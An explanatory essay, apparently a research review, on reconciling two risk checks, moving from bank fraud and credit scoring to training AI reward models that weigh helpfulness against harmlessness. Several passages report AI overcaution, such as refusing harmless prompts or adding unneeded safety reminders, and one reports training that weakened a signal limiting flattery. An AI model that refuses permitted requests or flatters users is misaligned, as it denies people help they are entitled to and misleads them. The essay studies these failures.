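International capital rules also need a way to classify a loss that involves both fraud and credit. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses, has separate calculations for credit risk and operational risk. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from external events. External events include fraud by outsiders, so a fraudulent loan could fit either calculation.

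Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, a bank leaves a fraud loss out of its operational loss data if it has already included the loss in credit risk-weighted assets, the measure of lending that determines capital for credit risk. Otherwise, it includes the loss in the operational data. The bank therefore doesn't hold capital twice for the same event, but a loss can stay classified as credit risk even after it is known to be fraud.

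Moving losses across this boundary changes how much capital a bank needs. The formula uses a business indicator, which measures a bank's size based mostly on its income and expenses. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion and average operational losses of €98 million a year needs €1.47 billion of capital for operational risk. If it recorded another €10 million of fraud each year as operational losses, the requirement would eventually rise by about €43 million. National supervisors can switch this effect off. In March 2026, US regulators proposed rules that would give the largest banks a non-modelled approach to operational risk, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026).

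These records would make poor training data for a fraud model in any case, because banks need only include events that cost at least €20,000. A typical consumer-loan fraud falls below that threshold unless the bank can group it with others from the same cause. But the Basel rule governs capital and doesn't stop a bank from keeping a separate record of why each loan failed, which it needs if it wants good labels.

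### Nobody sees how a declined loan would have turned out

Even careful labelling can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, because the bank never lent to them. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default, and rejected 337,277 applications. If LendingClub had lent to everybody, the default rate could in principle have been anywhere between 2% and 89%, because the outcomes of the 86% of applications it rejected are unknown.

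The rejected applicants were probably riskier. *RMT-Net* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average credit score of LendingClub applicants in 2018 was 702 for those approved and 632 for those rejected. But a lender that trains a model only on approved loans has little evidence about how much riskier rejected applicants are. Testing the model on approved loans doesn't reveal the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that such tests misrepresent a model's accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

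Lenders can't observe how rejected applicants would have repaid, so they try to estimate it, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version uses the existing credit model to label these applicants, then trains a new model on the larger set. If the old model is wrong about them, the new one learns the same mistakes. Another method, parcelling, groups rejected applicants by score and assumes they would default more often than approved applicants with similar scores. It works if the lender guesses the difference correctly.

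In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test such methods unusually well because they had data on loans a lender had approved at random. They built a reject-inference method that labels only a selected subset of rejected applicants. It outperformed the alternatives, but they concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a credit model.

They had more success measuring the model's performance. Their evaluation method combines the known outcomes of approved loans with prior estimates for the rejected ones, which gives a better estimate of how the model would perform on all applicants. Using it to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. A lender may therefore gain more from accurately estimating its current model's errors than from trying to repair the training data.

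Other results are more favourable to reject inference. Liu and colleagues trained one model to predict both default and the lender's past rejections. It beat the best competing methods by an average of 11.9% across ten datasets, on a standard measure of how well scores separate defaulters from other borrowers. The approach assumes that past rejections were a good guide to risk. That assumption is often reasonable, but it makes the method poorly suited to finding where the old policy was wrong.

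*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, concluding from a German bank's records that the data can't establish what the correction is supposed to correct. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the accepted applicants defaulted. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while sharply reducing recall, the share of actual defaulters that the model identifies. These objections are a good reason to trust the study with randomly approved loans more than studies without such loans.

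Random approvals are rare because they are expensive, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out. With the earlier figures, a $300-margin loan to somebody with a 5% fraud risk and a 20% default risk loses $592 on average, so a thousand such loans would cost the bank $592,000.

Kozodoi and colleagues explain that the bias from training a credit model only on accepted applicants is harder to correct when rejections depend on information the model doesn't have, such as a court judgment that an employee noticed. A fraud team can cause the same problem for the credit team by rejecting people because of their devices or internet addresses. When the credit team declines someone first, the fraud team can't observe whether that person would have committed fraud.

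### How far banks have combined fraud and credit

Banks could share data, scores, decisions or staff between the two functions, but there is little public evidence of any of these. The best recent source is the European workshops. Ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection, so at least seven used it for both. The table shows what the supervisors and the Federal Reserve report.

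| What a bank could share | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Data | The Federal Reserve advises banks to send findings from debt collection to both teams. Only a few of the 13 European banks said they effectively applied their data standards to AI models. |
| Scores | The European banks described credit scoring and fraud detection as separate uses of AI. |
| Decisions | Some banks automated small retail loans, while fraud models produced alerts for investigators. The workshop reports describe no rule that uses both scores. |
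| Teams | Some larger banks had central units that supplied AI models. The reports describe no merger of fraud and credit teams. |

Some banks may have gone further than these reports show. The supervisors asked about AI in general rather than integration, the banks described themselves, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small group. But central model units are a modest form of integration, because two teams can use the same tools and still choose their cutoffs separately.

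Most claims that banks profit from combining fraud and credit decisions come from companies that sell software for it. In the supervisors' evidence, banks reported that AI had reduced fraud losses and false alarms, but they had trouble quantifying the financial benefits, and none of these gains was measured by comparing separate and joint decisions. A convincing test would apply both designs to the same applications and compare the profits. It would also approve some loans at random to show what each design wrongly declined.

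American regulators now ask banks to consider how models affect one another. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011. It advises banks to assess each model's risk and the combined risk of all their models, including risk from interactions between models and from their reliance on the same data, assumptions or methods. It also recommends having independent experts with enough standing to force changes challenge the models. A bank that followed this advice would have good reason to test its fraud and credit cutoffs together.

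However, the guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve says it won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. Its definition of a model also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank might therefore not apply the guidance to a simple rule that declines anyone above either cutoff, even though that rule produced the bad decisions in the loan examples.

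The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has a separate framework to help examiners review those systems, including their use in credit decisions and fraud detection. The framework suggests stronger controls where failure would do more damage, but it doesn't require banks to add up the risks from different AI systems.

### What carries over to AI assistants

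The arithmetic of the loan examples applies to any system in which two checks weigh different risks against the same benefit. If an AI's answer could be misused and could also be dangerously wrong, its value has to outweigh both risks combined. A classifier that applies the same risk cutoff to every answer would allow too much risk when an answer is of little use and too little when it is very useful.

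AI developers face the same labelling problem as banks. If reviewers log a response that helped a scammer as merely low quality, the team that trains the fraud classifier may never see it, or may receive the conversation as an example of acceptable use. Mislabelled preference data can distort a reward model in a similar way. AI developers, like banks, need to record why something went wrong and send that record to every team that can learn from it.

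AI developers can check their refusals with less risk than banks can check their rejections. A bank has to lend money to an applicant it would normally reject to find out whether they would repay. A developer can have the assistant answer a random sample of blocked requests internally and show the answers to reviewers without sending them to users. This wouldn't reveal what the users intended to do, but it would show how many answers were harmless and how many would have given real help with something dangerous. The developer would have to pay the reviewers and protect users' privacy.

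The comparison is much weaker for valuing mistakes. A bank can express interest, defaults and fraud in dollars, and most of its losses eventually appear in its accounts. The 3% fraud risk in the first bad loan is not worth taking if a fraud costs more than about $4,365, and the bank can check past cases to see whether $5,000 is a better estimate than $4,000. An AI developer seldom learns what a user did with an answer, and there is no agreed dollar value for a poisoning or for a worried patient who got no help. Its estimates of harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, in which case a precise joint rule may give worse decisions than a rough, cautious cutoff.

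Banks also bear much of the cost of their own bad loans. They usually lose no more than roughly what they lent on any one loan, and profits on thousands of others can make up for it. But the worst harm from an AI answer, such as help with a biological weapon, falls on people outside the company and may be far too large for any number of useful answers to offset. The banking approach fits better where harm is frequent, limited and visible, such as spam sent through an assistant's email tools, because complaints and blocked accounts give the developer something like a record of losses.

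## Conflict inside reward models and their training data

An AI developer can train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, but training a single reward model on both kinds of preference is simpler. Experiments on small models suggest that the combined model is somewhat less accurate, partly because of the models' size and partly because of what developers ask their annotators.

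### What a mixed reward model loses

Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models to measure how much helpfulness and harmlessness interfere with each other. They started from six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. From each, they trained one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, one on its harmlessness comparisons and one on both, and they repeated this with three random seeds.

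They first tested each reward model on unseen comparisons of the kind it was trained on. With the smallest model in the SmolLM2 family, training on either goal alone gave about 70% accuracy, and training on both gave 64%. With the largest SmolLM2 model, the gap was about one point, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that larger reward models handle the mixture better. But the older GPT-2 family showed no such trend, and its largest model lost nearly six points, although its results varied a lot between seeds.

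They also used public tests in which the reward model has to score the right reply above a wrong one. The table shows averages across the models.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests (should refuse) | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests (should refuse) | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, harmful prompts (should refuse) | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
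| XSTest, harmless prompts (should answer) | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The mixed models lose to a specialist in every row. But the specialists have learned very little about when to refuse. Averaged over the two XSTest rows, each specialist gets about 52% right or slightly less, hardly better than guessing, while the mixed models get 75%. The mixed models do worst on dangerous requests, where they score the harmful answer above the refusal more than half the time.

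Tanwar and Atanasova put more weight on retention, which they define as the share of test items the mixed model ranks correctly among those that at least one specialist ranks correctly. Retention is 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These figures are less bad than they look, because the specialists disagree so often that one of them is right on almost every two-answer item. Retention therefore compares the mixed model with an ideal judge that always knows which specialist to trust, which no developer has.

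However, harmlessness-only models did better than helpfulness-only ones on some tests where the worse answer is designed to look more helpful at first glance, by 65% to 23% in one case. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool. It may instead just teach the model to favour the answer that looks less helpful, since the same models picked the better answer only 18% of the time on easy, ordinary instructions.

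### Neurons that serve both goals

Each layer of a language model computes thousands of intermediate values, called neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the neurons that were most active when the helpfulness-only model processed helpfulness data, and did the same for harmlessness. They then set the top 10% from each model to zero and reran the tests.

The harmlessness-only models lost about 12 points on harmlessness tests and gained slightly on helpfulness tests. The helpfulness-only models lost 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on harmlessness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons support one goal and suppress the other.

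A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that damaging any strongly biased model would move its accuracy towards chance, even if the damaged neurons had nothing to do with the opposite goal. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the average harmlessness-only model's accuracy from 99% to 71% on the XSTest prompts it should refuse, and raised it from 6% to 33% on those it should answer. Both figures moved towards the 50% expected from guessing, as did the specialists' results on nearly every other two-answer test. Switching off random neurons did less harm, so the selected ones clearly matter, but it is harder to say what they do.

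Of all the neurons on either specialist's list, about half appear on both, compared with 30% for random lists that take the same number from each layer. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons tied to only one goal never lowered scores by more than 1.2 points.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether shared neurons help with both goals or whether the goals conflict in them. They copied the shared neurons' activity into the mixed model, once from the helpfulness-only model and once from the harmlessness-only model. They scored +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, so the two goals seem to compete there. On helpfulness tests, the average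 was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, which is close to no effect.

These results come from small models and one dataset, although more than 500 public models have been trained on it. A dataset with more good answers to dangerous requests might produce less conflict in the same neurons.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found less sign of conflict in two reward models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. The study compared the patterns of internal activity that go with better answers on helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns and −1 means opposite ones, the similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. These similarities are weaker evidence against conflict than they seem, because whatever raises a model's score will tend to appear in all four patterns. But Skywork also relied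 on nearly the same components for all four qualities, so shared components alone don't show that goals conflict.

Nadaf also gives a reason to be cautious when interpreting a model's internals. In one Skywork example, a component in the last layer contributed 5.6 points to the difference between two answers' scores, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing a component in the first layer moved the score by 30 points. Each comparison used only one pair of answers, but the results support Tanwar and Atanasova's decision to switch neurons off instead of only observing which were active.

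### How two correct labels can contradict each other

Suppose two annotators compare the flat refusal and the full answer to the earlier question about mixing an opioid with a sedative. One follows instructions to choose the more helpful reply and picks the full answer. The other follows instructions to choose the less harmful reply and picks the refusal. If the developer pools their choices without recording the instructions, the reward model has to learn from two contradictory labels.

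The Bradley–Terry formula shows what the reward model will learn. If a share $q$ of the labels favours the full answer, the score gap that fits them best is

$$r(\text{full answer}) - r(\text{refusal}) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The gap is zero when there are equal numbers of each label, and 2.2 when 90% of the labels favor the full answer. The ranking depends on how many labels of each kind the developer collected. In Bai and colleagues' later batch, helpfulness comparisons outnumbered harmlessness ones by 26 to 1. If a pair received labels in that proportion, the full answer would score 3.3 points higher, although nobody had decided that helpfulness matters more.

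In real datasets, the two annotators rarely label the same pair. In Anthropic's data, a reward model can often infer from a hostile request that the harmlessness instruction applied, which is presumably how the mixed models learned as much as they did. This inference is less reliable when harmless and harmful requests look alike. Tanwar and Atanasova found that the mixed models' scores were closer to zero than the specialists', even on pairs the mixed models ranked correctly, and contradictory labels would have this effect.

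### Selecting pairs on which the goals agree

One remedy is to train only on pairs that don't contradict each other. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred answer scores higher on every objective:

$$r_j(x,y^+) > r_j(x,y^-)\quad\text{for every objective } j$$

In the first section's invented scores, the full answer is more helpful than the warning (2 against 1) but also more harmful (1.5 against −0.5), so the two form an inconsistent pair. The warning and the refusal are also an inconsistent pair. In a consistent pair, one answer is both less helpful and more harmful than the other. For example, an answer that confidently gives the wrong amounts might score 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmfulness, which is worse than the warning on both.

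Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. For methods that extend DPO, Xu and colleagues prove that adding a second objective doesn't work against the first if and only if the pair is consistent. Roughly, each pair pushes the policy towards its preferred answer, and a second objective can only strengthen or weaken that push. The theorem covers one pair at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that training on thousands of consistent pairs will improve performance on both objectives for new requests. Applying it also requires reward models that score the answers correctly.

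To test the idea, Xu and colleagues took a model they had trained to be harmless and trained it further for helpfulness on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers. They measured harmlessness on prompts that ask for harmful content, and helpfulness by how often GPT-4o chose the model's answers over those of an earlier version.

| Further training data | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate |
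|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but raised helpfulness by only 7 points instead of 36. Xu and colleagues think the smaller amount of data may be the cause. Another possible cause is that the discarded pairs were the ones that train a model to answer fully.

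They then built new pairs instead of only filtering old ones. For each prompt, they sampled eight more answers, scored all ten on every objective, and chose the consistent pair with the largest gap. When they trained on both goals at once, harmless replies rose from 56% with the original data to 96%, and the helpfulness win rate rose from 71% to 77%. The average of the two rose 23 points, to 86.7%. A rival method that also samples new answers, but picks pairs by their average score with no consistency rule, reached 82.0%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from sampling and scoring new answers, and about 5 points from the consistency rule.

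The rule can also trade helpfulness for harmlessness. When Xu and colleagues trained for harmlessness first and helpfulness second on another dataset, HelpSteer2, requiring consistency raised the share of harmless replies from 70% to 84% but lowered the helpfulness win rate from 70% to 63%. They found that adding back 5% to 10% of mildly inconsistent pairs could improve helpfulness with little loss of harmlessness, while adding back more than 20% could make harmlessness worse than under competing methods.

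Xu and colleagues report that 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 are inconsistent, but this doesn't mean that the goals conflict in 60% of requests. When both answers are harmless, a harmlessness model will still score one slightly higher, more or less at random. If the helpfulness model agreed with the dataset's label 80% of the time and the harmlessness model agreed 50% of the time by chance, both would agree with the label on only 40% of pairs. The other 60% would count as inconsistent without any real conflict. A developer could avoid this by ignoring score differences too small to matter.

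Consistent pairs can also reward unnecessary caution. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a software developer asks how to get the most out of an AI model, and the newly selected answer includes a reminder not to generate harmful or illegal content. The reminder may raise a harmlessness score, but it doesn't help the developer. A test with only harmful prompts can't show whether a policy has learned to add such unneeded warnings or refuses harmless requests more often.

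### Ranking safe answers first

Another remedy keeps the inconsistent pairs and changes their labels. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025) observe that a policy trained on a simple mixture of helpfulness and safety data can be both unhelpful and unsafe. In their example, the policy doesn't write a Python loop when asked, but it answers a question about whether cocaine or heroin feels better.

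Their method, BFPO, prefers any safe answer to any unsafe one, and prefers the more helpful of two safe answers. If both are unsafe, it prefers the less helpful one. For each pair they compute

$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}\,s_{\text{more}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_{\text{less}} - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $s_{\text{more}}$ is 1 if the more helpful answer is safe and 0 if it isn't, and $s_{\text{less}}$ does the same for the less helpful answer. The result is 1 if only the more helpful answer is safe, 0.5 if both are safe, −0.5 if neither is, and −1 if only the less helpful answer is safe. A positive value tells training to favour the more helpful answer and a negative one to favour the other. The size of the value sets how strong the preference should be.

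Zhang and colleagues compared this with other ways of training Mistral-7B, an open model. IPO in the table is a variant of DPO that trains the model toward a fixed gap between two answers instead of widening the gap without limit.

| Data and method | Harmless replies | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data, DPO | 62.9% | 11.0 |
| Safety data, DPO | 96.9% | 4.3 |
| Both, DPO | 39.7% | 14.7 |
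| Both, IPO | 89.8% | 13.2 |
| Both, BFPO | 95.2% | 13.3 |

DPO training on the mixture produced a less safe policy than DPO training on helpfulness data alone. That policy also had the highest helpfulness score in the table, so of the two failures, these averages confirm harmfulness but not unhelpfulness. IPO did far better on the same mixture without the new labels, which suggests that much of the damage came from the training method. BFPO's harmlessness score was still more than five points higher than IPO's.

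BFPO handles the drug question well if annotators mark the full answer as unsafe, since it then ranks the warning first, the refusal second and the full answer last. If they mark it as safe, BFPO ranks the full answer first. The ranking therefore depends on a yes-or-no safety label, which is especially hard to assign for a dual-use request. Zhang and colleagues also labeled every answer in their helpfulness dataset as safe, so any unsafe answers in it were used in training with the wrong label.

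### One reward model with nineteen labelled scores

A developer can also keep the judgments separate inside one reward model. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, which gives each answer 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and code style. ArmoRM learns these scores from ratings rather than from choices between pairs of answers, because a choice doesn't distinguish a rating of 5 against 1 from 3 against 2.

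A small second network, the gate, reads the request and decides how much each score should count. The final score is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r'_i(x,y)$$

where the weights $g_i(x)$ add up to 1. The adjusted scores $r'_i$ remove a bias towards long answers, which Wang and colleagues found in most of the original scores. They wanted safety to count heavily for requests that invite unsafe answers and very little for a maths problem.

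Suppose a full answer to the drug question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and the warning scores 0.6 and 0.8. If only these two scores count, the full answer gets the higher combined score when safety has less than a third of the weight. The gate can set a different weight for each request, but a nurse and a poisoner who type the same words get the same weight.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, while the ordinary reward model that Wang and colleagues built it on scored 83.6. Accuracy on safety pairs rose from 87.8% to 92.2%, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. Some of the gain may come from additional training data, so the result doesn't prove that separate scores are better.

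A score's label also doesn't guarantee what it measures. Only one of the 19 scores is explicitly about safety, and it was trained on 30,000 examples marked safe or unsafe. Two others are both called helpfulness, but Wang and colleagues kept them separate because American annotators had rated one dataset and GPT-4 the other, using different instructions.

Nadaf (2026) tested whether ArmoRM's reward lines up with recognisable concepts. The similarity between the pattern for helpfulness and the direction that raises the reward was only 0.08, compared with 0.29 in Skywork, on the same scale as before. But Nadaf averaged all 19 scores and left out the gate, so a weak match with any one concept is unsurprising. The result doesn't settle whether the safety score measures safety. Testing that would require pairs of responses that differ in safety but in little else, because otherwise a score could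 do well just by recognising good writing.

Testing reward models on separate kinds of preference is worth the effort. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested them on six kinds and found that they often had difficulty capturing several at once. The test results correlated strongly with how well language models performed after alignment training.

ArmoRM has had mixed results. Xu and colleagues used it to choose training pairs, and the resulting model gave 96% harmless replies. Zhang and colleagues used it as the reward in reinforcement learning and got only 65%, which they suspect was because its scores for different answers were too close together. The studies used different models and tests, but this explanation is plausible because choosing pairs depends mainly on how the answers rank, while reinforcement learning depends on the size of the reward relative to the penalty for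 drifting from the starting model. Nadaf found that the average score gap on safety pairs was about 0.1 in ArmoRM and 9.4 in Skywork, so a penalty that suits Skywork could overwhelm ArmoRM's reward.

### Which conflicts better labels can remove

Developers can resolve much of this conflict without giving up any helpfulness. They can ask annotators to compare each pair of replies separately for helpfulness and for safety, as in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset used by Zhang and colleagues. Where annotators have to choose between a refusal and a dangerous answer, developers can add a third reply that explains the risks without the dangerous details. Larger reward models may also learn to distinguish requests that small ones confuse.

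Better labels won't resolve the conflict over the question about drug amounts, because careful annotators should rate the full answer higher on both helpfulness and harm. Knowing that the request came from a hospital's system might resolve some cases. In the rest, someone has to decide how much risk the extra help justifies. Training only on consistent pairs avoids that decision, and the policy will then answer such questions based on what it learned from easier ones.

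A developer could estimate how common these cases are by sampling inconsistent pairs, collecting both judgments under clear instructions, adding better alternatives and counting the conflicts that remain. Xu and colleagues didn't run this test, so it is unclear how many of the inconsistent pairs in HelpSteer2 reflect a real conflict between the goals.

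## Adding the scores together with weights

Where helpfulness and safety really conflict, a developer can write down how much one is worth in terms of the other. Let $h$ be an answer's helpfulness score and $s$ its safety score, with higher scores for safer answers. Training then maximises the average of

$$R = w\,h + (1-w)\,s$$

where the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. At $w=0.5$, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for one lost point of safety. At $w=0.2$, it takes four extra points. This weighted sum expresses the trade-off in a single number, but the number often fails to produce the trade-off the developer intended.

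### How the weight selects an answer

One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of answers that no other answer dominates, where improving one objective always means giving up some of another. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that optimising a weighted sum always gives a result on the front if every weight is above zero.

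Changing the weight can move the result smoothly along the front. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two opposed rewards, which we can read as helpfulness, $h = 1-(1-y)^2$, and safety, $s = 1-y^2$. Answers run from $y=0$, a refusal, to $y=1$, a full answer. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the best answer is $y=w$, so the developer can reach any compromise by adjusting $w$. Equal weights, for example, give the answer halfway between, which scores 0.75 on both rewards.

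With other scores, no weight produces a compromise. Suppose the model can give only three answers.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum at $w=0.3$ | Sum at $w=0.5$ | Sum at $w=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Careful partial answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Full answer | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The partial answer is on the front, because the refusal is less helpful and the full answer is less safe. Yet it scores 0.4 at every weight, while either the refusal or the full answer always scores at least 0.5. A developer who slowly raised $w$ would see the model switch from refusing to answering in full as $w$ passed 0.5, and might wrongly conclude that no option in between existed.

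The two examples differ in the shape of the front. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that a weighted sum can reach every point on a front that bulges outward, but only the extremes of one that bends inward. Here, the partial answer lies below the straight line from the refusal to the full answer, which passes through (0.5, 0.5).

A model that refused half the time and answered in full the other half would average 0.5 on both scores, compared with 0.4 for the partial answer. One could therefore argue that the weighted sum is right to reject the partial answer. But that model would tell a random half of the poisoners the dose and turn away a random half of the worried patients. If that is worse than always giving the partial answer, the average scores don't capture what the developer cares about.

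The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces the problem. Under it, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. If the model initially gives the partial answer 60% of the time and each extreme 20%, then at $w=0.5$ the partial answer falls to 36% with $\beta=0.1$ and to 1% with $\beta=0.02$.

A different formula can select the partial answer. If training scores each answer by the lower of its two scores, the partial answer gets 0.4 and both extremes get 0. Multiplying the scores, as OpenAI does for safe-completions, has the same effect. Takakura and colleagues also list a smooth version of the minimum, which for equal weights is

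$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\tfrac12 e^{-\gamma h}+\tfrac12 e^{-\gamma s}\right)$$

When $\gamma$ is small, this is roughly the average of the two scores minus a penalty for how much they differ. At $\gamma=1$, each extreme gets 0.38 and the partial answer already wins. But the formula has to apply to each answer separately, because if it applies to the policy's average scores, flipping a coin between the extremes wins again.

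*RVPO* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind because averaging many rewards lets a model neglect some requirements. It reports better scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, with up to 17 criteria at once. This result is encouraging for cases where every requirement matters in every answer, but it doesn't show whether the penalty stops a model from refusing harmless questions.

### When the scores have different scales

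Equal weights give two rewards equal influence only if the rewards vary by similar amounts. Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

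A developer with several rewards can add them before this step. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, points out that the reward with the largest variance can then dominate even if the others have substantial weights. The invented scores below illustrate this with equal weights, a helpfulness scale from 0 to 10 and a safety scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised separately |
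|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | −1.32 | −0.37 |
| Warning without amounts | 6 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Full answer | 10 | 0 | 1.09 | −0.25 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them gives the full answer the highest total, because the whole range of the safety score changes the total by only as much as one point of helpfulness. With the same weights, normalising each reward separately before adding gives the warning the highest total.

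Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed separate normalisation for a related reason. Suppose a model writes two answers, each graded on two pass-or-fail tests. If one answer fails both, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or two. Their method gives 0.71 for one and 1.41 for two, then rescales the results across the whole batch. In training a small model to use software tools, it raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they instead used GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the required format.

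Those tests covered tools, mathematics and code. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on helpfulness and safety and found a much smaller gain. Separate normalisation raised the average helpfulness score from 5.11 to 5.17. The safety score rose from 6.41 to 6.44, which is within the variation between training runs.

Normalising can also make trivial differences look important. If two answers have safety scores of 0.98 and 0.97, dividing by their spread turns that gap into the same advantage as a gap between 1 and 0. A low weight doesn't always prevent this. If a developer adds the weighted rewards before normalising, and only the low-weighted one varies within a group, the division cancels its weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this happening with a small extra reward for AI agents. Varying the reward's coefficient tenfold made no consistent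 difference to the size of its contribution to the update, and training collapsed at every setting.

The opposite failure occurs when every sampled answer is equally unsafe. All the safety scores are then the same, so the safety advantage is zero and no weight can increase it. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that if training also rewards variety, the model may spread its probability over a wider range of unsafe answers. The developer needs to get at least one safe answer into the group, for example by adding one written by a person.

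### Why a weight doesn't keep its meaning

Even when the scores are on a common scale, a model may learn an easy objective first, whatever its weight. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and to keep its answers short, the second being much easier. Cutting the weight on shortness from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on a hard competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

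They got better results by rewarding shortness only when the answer was correct. With separate normalisation, this raised accuracy on the same test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The remedy doesn't transfer directly to safety. Bai and colleagues found that refusing is the easy skill there, but a developer can't reward harmlessness only when an answer is helpful, because a correct refusal of a dangerous request would then get no reward.

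Retraining a reward model can change the trade-off too. If clearer instructions raise annotators' agreement about a pair of answers from 73% to 88%, the gap between the answers' Bradley–Terry safety scores doubles. Safety then counts twice as much in the weighted sum, even though the weight is unchanged. Replacing the reward model can have a far larger effect. Going by the score gaps Nadaf measured, replacing ArmoRM with Skywork at a fixed weight would multiply the influence of safety by about 94.

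The policy changes as well. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) warns that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the policy writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so Meta collected new comparisons before each round of training. Adding a new reward can also weaken the old ones. For example, when OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training, it weakened the signal that had limited flattery. After any such change, a developer should therefore choose the weight again by checking which answers score highest, rather than reuse the old number.

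### Llama 2's switch between two reward models

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it thought one model would struggle with both. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On its safety comparisons, the safety model was only slightly more accurate, at 64.5% to 62.8%. Both models did much better on the safety comparisons where annotators had rated one answer significantly better.

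Instead of adding the two scores, Meta switched between them. Let $R_s$ be the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1. The combined score was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then stretched the combined scores with a logarithmic formula and rescaled them to a standard average and spread.

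With the switch, a high helpfulness score can't make up for a very low safety score. The switch can also select a compromise that no weight would select. In the three-answer example, if the prompt has no tag, the refusal gets its helpfulness score of 0, the full answer gets its safety score of 0, and the partial answer wins with 0.4. If the prompt has a tag, the refusal wins with its safety score of 1. Helpfulness doesn't affect the score on tagged prompts, so a careful answer beats a refusal only if the safety model scores it higher.

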